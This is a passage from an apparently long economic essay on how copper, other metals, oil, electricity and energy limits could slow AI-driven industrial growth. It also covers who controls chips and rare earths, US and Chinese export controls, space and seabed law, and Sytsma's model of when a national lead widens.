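The last row is probably too optimistic. An economy ten times its present size would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, but the USGS estimates imply that only about 5 billion tonnes remain, including deposits nobody has found. On Binder's assumptions, the economy would use all of it by the time it was seven times its present size. In the appendix, Binder also gives identified resources as 2.1 billion tonnes without mentioning that this includes 600 million already mined. He warns that he wrote the appendices with a lot of help from AI and that they are less polished than his main text.

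Ordinary rock contains far more copper than ore deposits do, but the copper is much harder to extract. In ore, copper forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can free by crushing the rock and then float to the surface of a tank. This stops being practical at a grade of about 0.2 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of other minerals, and a refinery would have to break down the whole rock chemically. The geologist Brian Skinner called this the mineralogical barrier. Extracting copper beyond it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne. Based on the energy used per tonne today, extracting 800 million tonnes from ordinary rock would take roughly five to fifty years of the world's present energy use.

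Long before that, manufacturers would switch from copper to aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which most industries could accept.

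The main cost of aluminium is electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. If 400 million tonnes of aluminium replaced all 800 million tonnes of copper in the first doubling, smelting it would take about 6,000 terawatt-hours, or two weeks of the world's present energy use. Copper would be harder to replace in some uses, but cables and windings are a large part of the demand.

Expensive copper would do little to slow growth in Binder's model. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, because mining is a small part of what it takes to build machines.

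### Other metals

The appendix makes similar estimates for other metals:

| Metal | Equipment per tonne at 2 times today's economy | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron matters most, since a fast-growing industrial economy would consist largely of steel. It is plentiful, and even poor iron ore contains about half as much metal as the best. Lithium is also plentiful. Binder calculates that reserves of 30 million tonnes would last 125 years at an output of 240,000 tonnes a year, but USGS estimates that output reached 290,000 tonnes in 2025. At that rate, the reserves would last about 103 years.

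Nickel is cheap now. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) reports that world production has exceeded consumption every year since 2022, and that the price fell by 11 percent in 2025. But less than 2 percent of the world's nickel is in the richest tenth of its deposits, so costs would climb early in a boom. One region of the Pacific seabed holds about 270 million tonnes more, roughly twice the reserves on land, but as of 2025 nobody had mined it commercially.

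Rare earths are a different problem because they occur together in fixed proportions. Dysprosium helps the magnets in electric motors work at high temperatures, but it is a tiny part of the ore. To get enough of it, miners might have to extract 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths and throw most of them away. Motors can also work without magnets, or with ordinary ferrite magnets, which store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Either option would make robots and vehicles heavier or less efficient, but manufacturers could still build them.

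### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil could run short much sooner than metal. People have burned about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil burned so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. At that rate, growing the economy to four times its present size would take another 1.5 trillion barrels, which is all the oil left. Vehicles and chemical plants would also use oil in the meantime, so it would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

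Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal for much longer. Companies already know how to make liquid fuel from both. But burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also calculates how fast the economy could grow on electricity alone. The rates below assume that factories run as they would in an emergency, and they use projected 2030 costs for nuclear and solar power. They don't yet include construction delays or any consumption.

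| Source of energy | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 18 months |

Electricity slows growth because nuclear plants, solar panels and batteries require a lot of equipment up front. Batteries account for most of the difference in the solar case, since the rate without them would be 0.68. Four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running overnight, so a real solar economy would need more batteries, another power source, or factories that stopped after dark.

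This casts some doubt on Binder's main result, a doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years. He allows for poorer ore and the switch away from fossil fuels by assuming that mines and wells need twice as much equipment, which lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.70. His own estimates for an electric economy are much lower. With solar power, batteries and his usual construction delays, the rate would be about 0.40 and doubling would take about 1.7 years. The faster-growing solar design in the fourth part of his series could eventually remove this disadvantage, but companies would first have to develop it.

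### Opening mines and power stations

These growth rates would be possible only if mines could expand fast enough. In Binder's model of the transition, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and then again in 2.3. If the amount of copper in use grew at the same rate, mines would have to produce an average of 186 million tonnes a year during the first doubling, eight times what they produce now, and 30 times current production during the second.

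Mining has never grown that fast for long. According to USGS, mines outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes of lithium in 1994, and mines worldwide produced 290,000 tonnes in 2025. Leaving out the United States, the largest producer in 1994, exaggerates the growth, but even on these figures output doubled only about every five and a half years. Rare-earth output took about twelve years to double over the same period. Miners were responding to ordinary demand, so output might have been able to grow faster. Robots could drill, dig and build roads around the clock, and buyers who badly needed copper would pay far more for it.

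But a new mine can easily take ten years to go from discovery to production, much of it spent on exploration, permits and negotiations with local people. If mines still took that long and output had to double every 2.3 years, companies would need to be developing about 19 times the world's existing capacity at once. For the first ten years, before any of the new mines opened, the extra metal would have to come from existing mines, scrap and stockpiles. Refineries, which turn the ore into metal, could cause further delay.

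Electricity supply is also growing far more slowly than automated industry would require. American electricity consumption has barely increased since 2007. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* estimates that data centres due by 2030 could alone raise demand by 3 percent a year, and says the biggest risk to that forecast is whether the power sector can supply them. Doubling energy production in 4.3 years would require growth of about 17 percent a year. Since gas turbines are quicker to install than the nuclear plants and transmission lines that NCEA described, an economy growing that fast would probably start with gas, even if the plan were to use solar or nuclear power later.

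### Whether substitutes would keep pace

An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times today's GDP. This is almost certainly true for oil and copper, and a 30-fold increase is less than five doublings. How much this would limit growth depends on how quickly industry could switch to other resources.

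Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resources would be a serious bottleneck. They point out that shortages have never capped the growth of world output, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. They add that the human body is made mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements, so something as capable as a person doesn't require rare metals. They accept that resources might still run short along the way.

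The historical argument is weaker for an economy that doubles every year or two. At 3 percent growth, engineers have 23 years to adapt before demand for a metal doubles. AI could design an aluminium motor in an afternoon, but manufacturers would still have to rebuild their production lines and smelters would have to expand. Some materials have also remained hard to produce efficiently despite decades of effort. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* mentions that titanium producers still use the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. And the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, so better technology could cut their energy use by at most about half.

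### How a small input can slow a large economy

Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of the world's income. Trammell and Korinek use a simple model to show how such a small input could still affect growth. Once machines do all the work, output in the model is:

Y = A·K^(1−b)·W^b

K again includes the AI workers and robots, W is a fixed quantity of natural resources, and b is the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. If b is 5 percent, doubling the machines raises output by 93 percent instead of 100 percent. This small loss accumulates, and after ten doublings each machine produces about 29 percent less than at the start.

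Better technology can make up for this. In the long run machines and output grow at the same rate, g, so the model gives:

g = growth of A + (1 − b)g

g = growth of A / b

With the resource share, b, at 5 percent, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. An economy could therefore sustain growth of 0.59 a year, Binder's rate at emergency use, if technology improved by about 3 percent a year. If the resource share were 20 percent, the same growth would require technology to improve by 12 percent a year. Without any improvement, growth would eventually stop, but in the earlier example of a country that reinvests half its output, this would take about 33 doublings of the machines.

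All this assumes that the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is 1. A lower elasticity would cap output, as it did in the earlier example with software. Here is what happens to an economy that starts with a 5 percent resource share and gets no new resources or technology:

| Number of machines | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Resource share if elasticity is 0.5 |
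|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 times | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 times | 79 | 17 | 84% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 20 | 100% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise more than twentyfold, or a little over four doublings. Resources' small share of income today is therefore weak evidence that they won't matter later.

Trammell and Korinek consider a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. The resource share isn't noticeably rising, and they argue that rare earths shouldn't hold growth back permanently, because they are common in the Earth's crust and can be extracted with enough energy. They may well be right over decades, as industries substitute other materials. But in the first few years, oil wells and copper mines can't expand quickly and factories can't easily switch materials, so the lower elasticity seems more realistic.

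### How many doublings the Earth allows

Energy would be the hardest limit to escape, because every physical process needs it. People now use about 18 terawatts, less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Capturing all of that sunlight would let energy use double about twelve more times, but it would require covering all the land and oceans with perfectly efficient panels.

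Binder's solar panels would supply an average of 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place. At that rate, panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts. Nuclear power needs much less land, but all its energy ends up as heat. At a hundred times today's energy use, the heat would be about 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight.

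| Limit | Energy use compared with today | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 33 times | 5.1 |
| Nuclear heat comparable to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 times | 6.6 |
| Solar panels on all land | 330 times | 8.4 |
| All sunlight reaching the surface | Over 5,000 times | 12.3 |

Metals might limit solar power before land did. To supply 1,000 terawatts, Binder's design would require 259 million tonnes of nickel and 12 million tonnes of tin, about twice the present reserves of each. Covering all land with these panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, slightly more than the USGS estimates is left. These totals exclude the factories and vehicles that would use the power. The panels are meant to last only a year, so the economy would have to recycle nearly all their materials or mine them again every year.

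If an economy's energy use grew slowly at first and then doubled every 1.2 years, it would need solar panels on a tenth of the world's land about ten years after full automation, and on all of it about four years later. Output could keep growing after that if each product required less energy, but there is little room to reduce the energy needed to produce metals.

These limits matter for Davidson's argument that a leading bloc could outgrow the rest of the world. If energy use rose in step with output, a bloc that started with 60 percent of world output would, by the time it reached 99 percent, need about a third of the power that solar panels on all the world's land could supply. Davidson's alliance, which starts with 50.5 percent, would need seven times what those panels could supply.

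## Who gains from control of scarce resources

A first mover that ran short of copper, chips or electricity would have to get them from their owners, many of whom are in other countries. The owners might refuse to sell until the first mover shared its technology or income. But if the first mover were already much richer than everyone else, it might buy the mines and factories and then decide which of its rivals could use them.

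The owners' bargaining power would depend partly on how many of them there were. Several continents have copper mines, so a country that withheld its copper would mostly enrich other producers, while a sole supplier could demand a much higher price. Bargaining power would also depend on how long a supplier could delay the leader. If the leader was nine months ahead, a supplier that could delay its factories by nine months could erase the whole lead, even if the leader would have found a replacement within two years.

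### Who holds what

The United States designs the best AI chips and owns most of the computing power, but relies on foreign companies to make the chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from the Netherlands. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies AI chips with data.

China's strength is in materials and manufacturing. In 2024 it refined 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share of the magnets at 94 percent. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) puts its share of gallium, a metal used in specialised chips, at 99 percent. The copper figures below are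 USGS estimates, and most of the shares are for 2024.

| Input | Main holders | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% |
| Gallium | China | 99% |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | 94% |
| Magnet rare earths, refined | China | 91% |
| Magnet rare earths, mined | China | 60% |
| Copper, refined | China | 44% |
| Copper, mined | Chile, Congo, Peru | 23%, 14%, 11% |
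| Electricity generation | China, United States | About 32%, 14% |
| Manufacturing | China, United States | About 28%, 17% |

Owning a deposit gives a country less power if another country refines the ore. Chile and Congo mine far more copper than China, but China refines more than any other country. The Gulf states are attractive places for data centres because they have cheap gas, strong sunshine and money to invest, but they have to import the chips.

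### What the owners could earn

Natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income today. Suppose a country has no AI or machines of its own but owns a fifth of the world's resources, which brings it 1 percent of world income. The rest of the world then builds ten times as many machines, while the quantity of resources stays the same. What happens to the country depends on how easily machines can replace resources:

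| Elasticity of substitution | All resource owners' share of world income | This country's share | Rise in its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 6.9% | 48-fold |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 9-fold |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 3-fold |

A country that owns a scarce resource gets richer in every case, but its wealth grows faster than the machine owners' only if the resource is hard to replace, as it probably would be in the first few years of a boom. Resource owners might therefore do best early on, when the first mover is trying to turn its software into industrial strength.

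The same numbers give the leader a reason to buy resources early. Suppose a mine earns $1 billion a year and its owner would sell it for $10 billion. If its income then rose 48-fold, the buyer would get its money back in under three months. An owner who foresaw the boom would ask for far more, but a country that had built AGI in secret might be the only one that foresaw it. The host country's government could still tax the new owner heavily or take the mine back, so keeping the mine and its income would depend on the leader's influence over that government.

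### American controls on AI chips

The United States has tested its leverage over chips for four years. In October 2022 it blocked sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is now two generations behind the company's best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions that included a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

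China turned most of the chips away. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet allowed into the mainland, because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

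Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this too. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

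The need for American permission can apply even to chips that are already installed, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If a data centre in the Gulf started renting enough computing to a Chinese company, its owner would need that permission. A Gulf state can therefore own the building, the power supply and the chips and still not be free to choose the customers.

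The effect will depend on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If the United States stopped both, China would lose about two fifths of the total. Smuggling has been difficult to stop. In December 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*.

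Withholding chips costs America little while other buyers are waiting for them. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia replied that, because of its backlog of orders, the rule would not reduce its total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A first mover that needed every chip for its own AI workers would have even less reason to sell any to a rival.

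But the controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia once had 95 percent of the Chinese market, and by late 2025 it had almost none. When the first H200s arrived in August 2026, Chinese chips had already taken over the market, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). If AGI comes within a few years, China's present shortage of computing power will probably matter more than the growth of its chip industry. If AGI takes 15 years, the controls may have helped China build a supply chain that America can't cut off.

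### Chinese controls on minerals

China has used its leverage more recently and got results faster. It restricted gallium exports in August 2023, and prices jumped. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many people saw as retaliation for tighter chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

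That October it announced much broader controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export even products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports. Within weeks he and Xi Jinping had agreed a truce, and China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies half owned by blacklisted firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

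Chinese rare-earth exports rose by 75 percent in October 2025 after three months of decline, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Despite the truce, shipments to the United States a year later were still about 75 percent below their pre-control level, according to an estimate by the think tank CSIS in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The April 2025 licensing system remained in place throughout, so Chinese officials could slow deliveries without announcing a ban.

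At the end of 2026 the truce was barely holding. China had extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, and of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Sales to the American military remained illegal. China threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, but announced the second extension eight days later. An economist at the bank Natixis said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that reimposing the rare-earth controls would have destroyed the truce, and that China wanted to prevent further American restrictions.

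An embargo also encourages customers to find other suppliers, though this has been slow so far. In November 2025, none of the Western projects to refine gallium and similar metals was likely to produce much within a year. Trump predicted in November 2026 that America would catch up with China on rare earths in ten months, which met with scepticism, according to the newsletter Trade War. Even if he was right, a nine-month lead in AGI would end before America caught up.

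### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to bring the owners of scarce inputs into one group. In December 2025 it announced Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands, Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have joined the original agreement. Taiwan, which makes the chips, was not among the ten November signatories.

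These countries would cover most of what an American first mover needed to make chips, apart from Taiwan's factories and China's refined minerals. But they have so far agreed only to protect their supply chains together, draw up a joint list of critical technologies and set up working groups. Hindustan Times says the true test will be whether members get better access to chips, minerals and energy. In a shortage, American and Japanese companies might want the same Korean memory chips, and the joint list would not determine who got them.

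The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could also bargain together. If they all insisted on access to American AI in return for their machines, memory and materials, the United States would find it much harder to replace them than if each negotiated alone.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have neither the best AI nor a monopoly on anything it needs. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Anton Leicht argues that these countries could become permanently irrelevant if AI progress continues and American developers collect most of the gains. Their people might live better than they do now, but the countries would keep falling further behind and have little power to resist a stronger country's demands.

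Leicht worries partly about access. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to a few users in April 2026, none were foreign companies or governments, and American officials objected when Anthropic wanted to add more users. By late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. The American government later used its export-control powers to cut off access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, around the world. It could also cut off a country that refused to sell it minerals.

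A government might respond by protecting its own AI companies from foreign competition. Leicht thinks this would be a trap. Manufacturers that had to use worse AI would fall behind foreign ones and need protection too, and so would the companies that bought their products. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that shut itself out of an AI boom would grow more slowly than the rest of the world, so opening up would get harder every year.

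He would rather see such countries sell the leader something it needs. They could offer land and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. Washington would be reluctant to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for. Other countries could specialise in the physical work that AI can't do by itself. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers, and India has large drug factories. Southern Europe could rely on tourism, which AI may not make any cheaper.

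The alternative is to build a frontier model without the United States. Leicht has elsewhere estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, which they could afford but probably wouldn't pay. They would also need some three million advanced American chips, and to get them they might have to threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory.

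The income table suggests a less gloomy outcome for some of these countries. If AI made thinking almost free and machines abundant, the owners of scarce inputs would receive a larger share of the world's income, even if they built no AI. The result is similar in Davidson's example of German factories that use American AI, when several AI companies compete for customers.

Who gains depends largely on which inputs stay scarce. Leicht's best examples, such as lithography and skilled manufacturing, depend on knowledge that a first mover's AI might eventually reproduce, and he accepts that none of these positions would be permanent. The first mover couldn't create a copper deposit or a sunny desert, so Chile might keep its leverage longer than the Netherlands. But the Netherlands could probably demand more in the first year or two, because the Dutch lithography company ASML has no competitors,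 while Chile has many.

### Stockpiles, substitutes and threats

A leader that expected an embargo could stockpile resources, but the faster its economy grew, the sooner the stockpile would run out. A stockpile equal to a year's use at today's rate would last about nine months if use doubled every year, and about three months if it doubled every month. Such a stockpile might still be enough to protect a short lead.

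An embargo on durable goods also takes time to have an effect. The chips and robot magnets a country already owns keep working after imports stop, so its output doesn't fall, though it can't expand as quickly. If it lost its fuel or electricity instead, its factories would stop within days or weeks.

Substitution limits how much a supplier can charge. Buyers could, for example, replace rare-earth magnets with ferrite ones and copper with aluminium. A supplier that raises its price too far, or cuts off a customer even once, gives that customer a reason to pay for the switch. China may therefore gain more from threatening to stop rare-earth exports than from stopping them for long. America has the same problem with chip exports. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when better ones will be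 available.

The leader could also threaten to impose tariffs on the supplier, withdraw military protection or, as a last resort, seize the resource by force. When Trump threatened China with a 100 percent tariff, China was strong enough to negotiate a truce on fairly equal terms. Congo or Chile could not do that alone, though either could turn to a rival power for protection. A supplier that used the leader's AI to run its hospitals, banks and power grid would be in an even weaker position.

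### Resources nobody owns

The resources discussed so far all have owners, but Davidson's essay for Forethought also considers resources that nobody owns, above all the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. After capturing all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, people could double their energy use about 31 more times if they could collect the rest of the Sun's output and had enough raw materials for the equipment. At one doubling every 1.2 years, this would take about 37 years.

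Davidson argues that space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives the United States 90 percent of world output. Once it has invented nearly everything there is to invent, other countries would catch up by copying its technology. But if it has taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy by then, they would still have only a tenth of the energy, even with equal technology.

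He is less sure that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others realised that they would be helpless if it took more. But it might persuade them not to interfere by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything.

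The advantage of arriving first depends on how quickly machines could copy themselves in space. Suppose two countries launch identical self-copying factories six months apart, and both fleets grow at the same rate until they have used every available site. If the fleets double every month, the first country ends up with 64 times as many sites as the second, or over 98 percent of them. If they double once a year, the first country gets only 59 percent. In the monthly case, the second country could make up for its delay only by launching 64 times as many factories, so it would have a strong reason to stop the first launch.

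### Space and seabed law

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, would forbid the most obvious land grabs in space. It lets every country explore and use space, but bans "national appropriation" of any part of it by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Governments must also authorise and supervise their companies' activities there, so a country couldn't avoid the ban by using a private firm.

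The Outer Space Treaty doesn't make clear who owns the resources people extract. A 2015 American law lets citizens keep the minerals they obtain from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for an international system to manage such resources, but none of the three countries that launch their own astronauts has joined it. Sunlight is even harder to classify. If a country filled the best orbits with solar collectors, it could argue that it was only using space, and its rivals could object that they had no room left for their own collectors.

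The rules for the deep seabed are stricter. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. An applicant for a metal nodule mine must normally offer an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves one half for itself or for developing countries. A similar rule in space would prevent the first arrival from taking everything. But the United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

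Neither treaty has a police force, and a member can leave either one by giving a year's notice. If a first mover ignored the law, other countries would have to enforce it, which would be easiest while the first mover still needed their chips, metals and launch sites.

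## When a temporary lead widens and when it closes

The leader could spend its extra income on more chips and better AI while rivals copied it, so its lead might grow or shrink depending on which effect was stronger. Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report models the two effects with equations to find out when a temporary lead would become a decisive economic advantage.

### Four gaps

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in the quality of their AI and production methods. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much work their AI does. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and power that run the AI, and the capital gap, k, covers other machines and buildings.

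The gaps are natural logarithms of the leader's advantage. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. When a gap doubles, the lead is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

The income gap, y, depends on the others:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the capital and income gaps both soon reach x + z. If investors respond slowly, the income gap takes years to reach that size.

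Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h. It holds deployment back when the leader lacks the hardware to run its AI.

The constants φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's initial advantages, which fade after a head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, since wide use produces data and experience. Better technology leads firms to adopt more AI (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

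The three λs measure how fast each gap would grow or shrink on its own. They are usually negative, meaning the gaps shrink, because followers copy the leader and build their own hardware. With a λ of −0.14, a gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. But λx can be positive if better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than rivals can copy it. Sytsma compares this case to an intelligence explosion.

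### With plenty of hardware

If hardware isn't scarce and λx is negative, the lead widens when:

βρ > λx·λz

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own, so both λs are −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which exceeds 0.04, so the lead widens. If both gaps start at 1, each loses 0.2 in a year but gains 0.3 from the other. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and each gap loses 0.2 but gains only 0.1, so the lead closes.

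Sytsma calls this loop between use and improvement the development flywheel. Copying alone would close the technology gap, but deployment keeps reopening it, which can make a lead permanent. If λx is positive, the lead widens for all the other values in his ranges.

### With scarce hardware

A chip shortage might seem to help the follower, because the leader can't use AI that it has no chips to run. But a richer leader can build more hardware, use more AI, learn more from using it and get richer still. If investment responds quickly, the test for a widening lead becomes:

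βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the same example, with λh also at −0.2 and β and ρ at 0.3, the lead widens if μ is 0.1, because the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead closes. The lead widens only if μ is above 0.08. Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003, based on current spending on cloud infrastructure, to 0.1, which represents a wartime effort costing about 10 percent of GDP. The leader in this example would therefore have to spend almost as heavily as a country at war to widen its lead.

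The table shows what would happen to a twofold income lead over 20 years, assuming quick investment and gaps that start in the proportions they would eventually settle into:

| Hardware | Feedback | Test | Income lead after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | β = ρ = 0.3 | 0.09 > 0.04 | 167-fold |
| Plentiful | β = ρ = 0.1 | 0.01 < 0.04 | 1.1-fold |
| Scarce | β = ρ = 0.3, μ = 0.1 | 0.03 > 0.02 | 3.6-fold |
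| Scarce | β = ρ = 0.3, μ = 0.05 | 0.015 < 0.03 | 1.3-fold |

Sytsma describes scarce hardware as a possible moat for the leader. The third row shows that a lead can keep growing through a shortage, but far more slowly than it would with plenty of hardware. The same is true for any values in the model, because the technology gap grows with the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. A shortage therefore can't preserve a technology lead that would otherwise have closed.

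Hardware might protect a real leader better than this. Sytsma assumes that chips improve AI only by letting more people use it. If research also depends on chips for experiments, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's two models, a leader that owned most of the world's chips could extend its technology lead directly. But the need for chips would also limit how much the leader's AI could speed up its research.

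### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the right values for these equations, so Sytsma drew them at random and simulated 20 years of each race. He ran 500 races for each combination of four head starts and two investment speeds.

| Head start | Lead closes, fast investment | Lead closes, slow investment | Hundredfold lead, fast investment | Hundredfold lead, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
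| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

To become a hundred times as rich in 20 years as a rival that starts out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Once it was that far ahead, a leader reinvesting at the top of Sytsma's range would spend ten times the rival's entire output on hardware each year.

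In the remaining runs, the lead was widening but hadn't reached a hundredfold. The leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so many leads that count as self-reinforcing in the model would hardly look decisive to anyone living through them.

A longer head start made extreme leads more common but barely changed how often the lead closed. Part of this effect comes from the large starting advantages. With average values and quick investment, they would make the leader about 28 percent richer after three months and more than seven times richer after two years, before any feedback or copying.

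Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold lead, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in scarce hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. Leaders that started with a flywheel usually ran short of hardware as they deployed more AI. In a summary for general readers, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold lead at about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

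### Why half the runs is not a 50 percent chance

About half of all runs ended in a hundredfold lead, but that share is weak evidence of how likely such a lead is, because it depends on which values of λx Sytsma chose to explore. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five draws out of eight. He presents the results as scenarios rather than forecasts.

This choice strongly affects the estimated chance of a hundredfold lead. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold lead. Of the other 1,500, only about 5 percent did, and the lead closed in more than half. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave a positive λx only a 10 percent chance would put the chance of a hundredfold lead at about 13 percent. With a 50 percent chance of a positive λx, it would be 42 percent.

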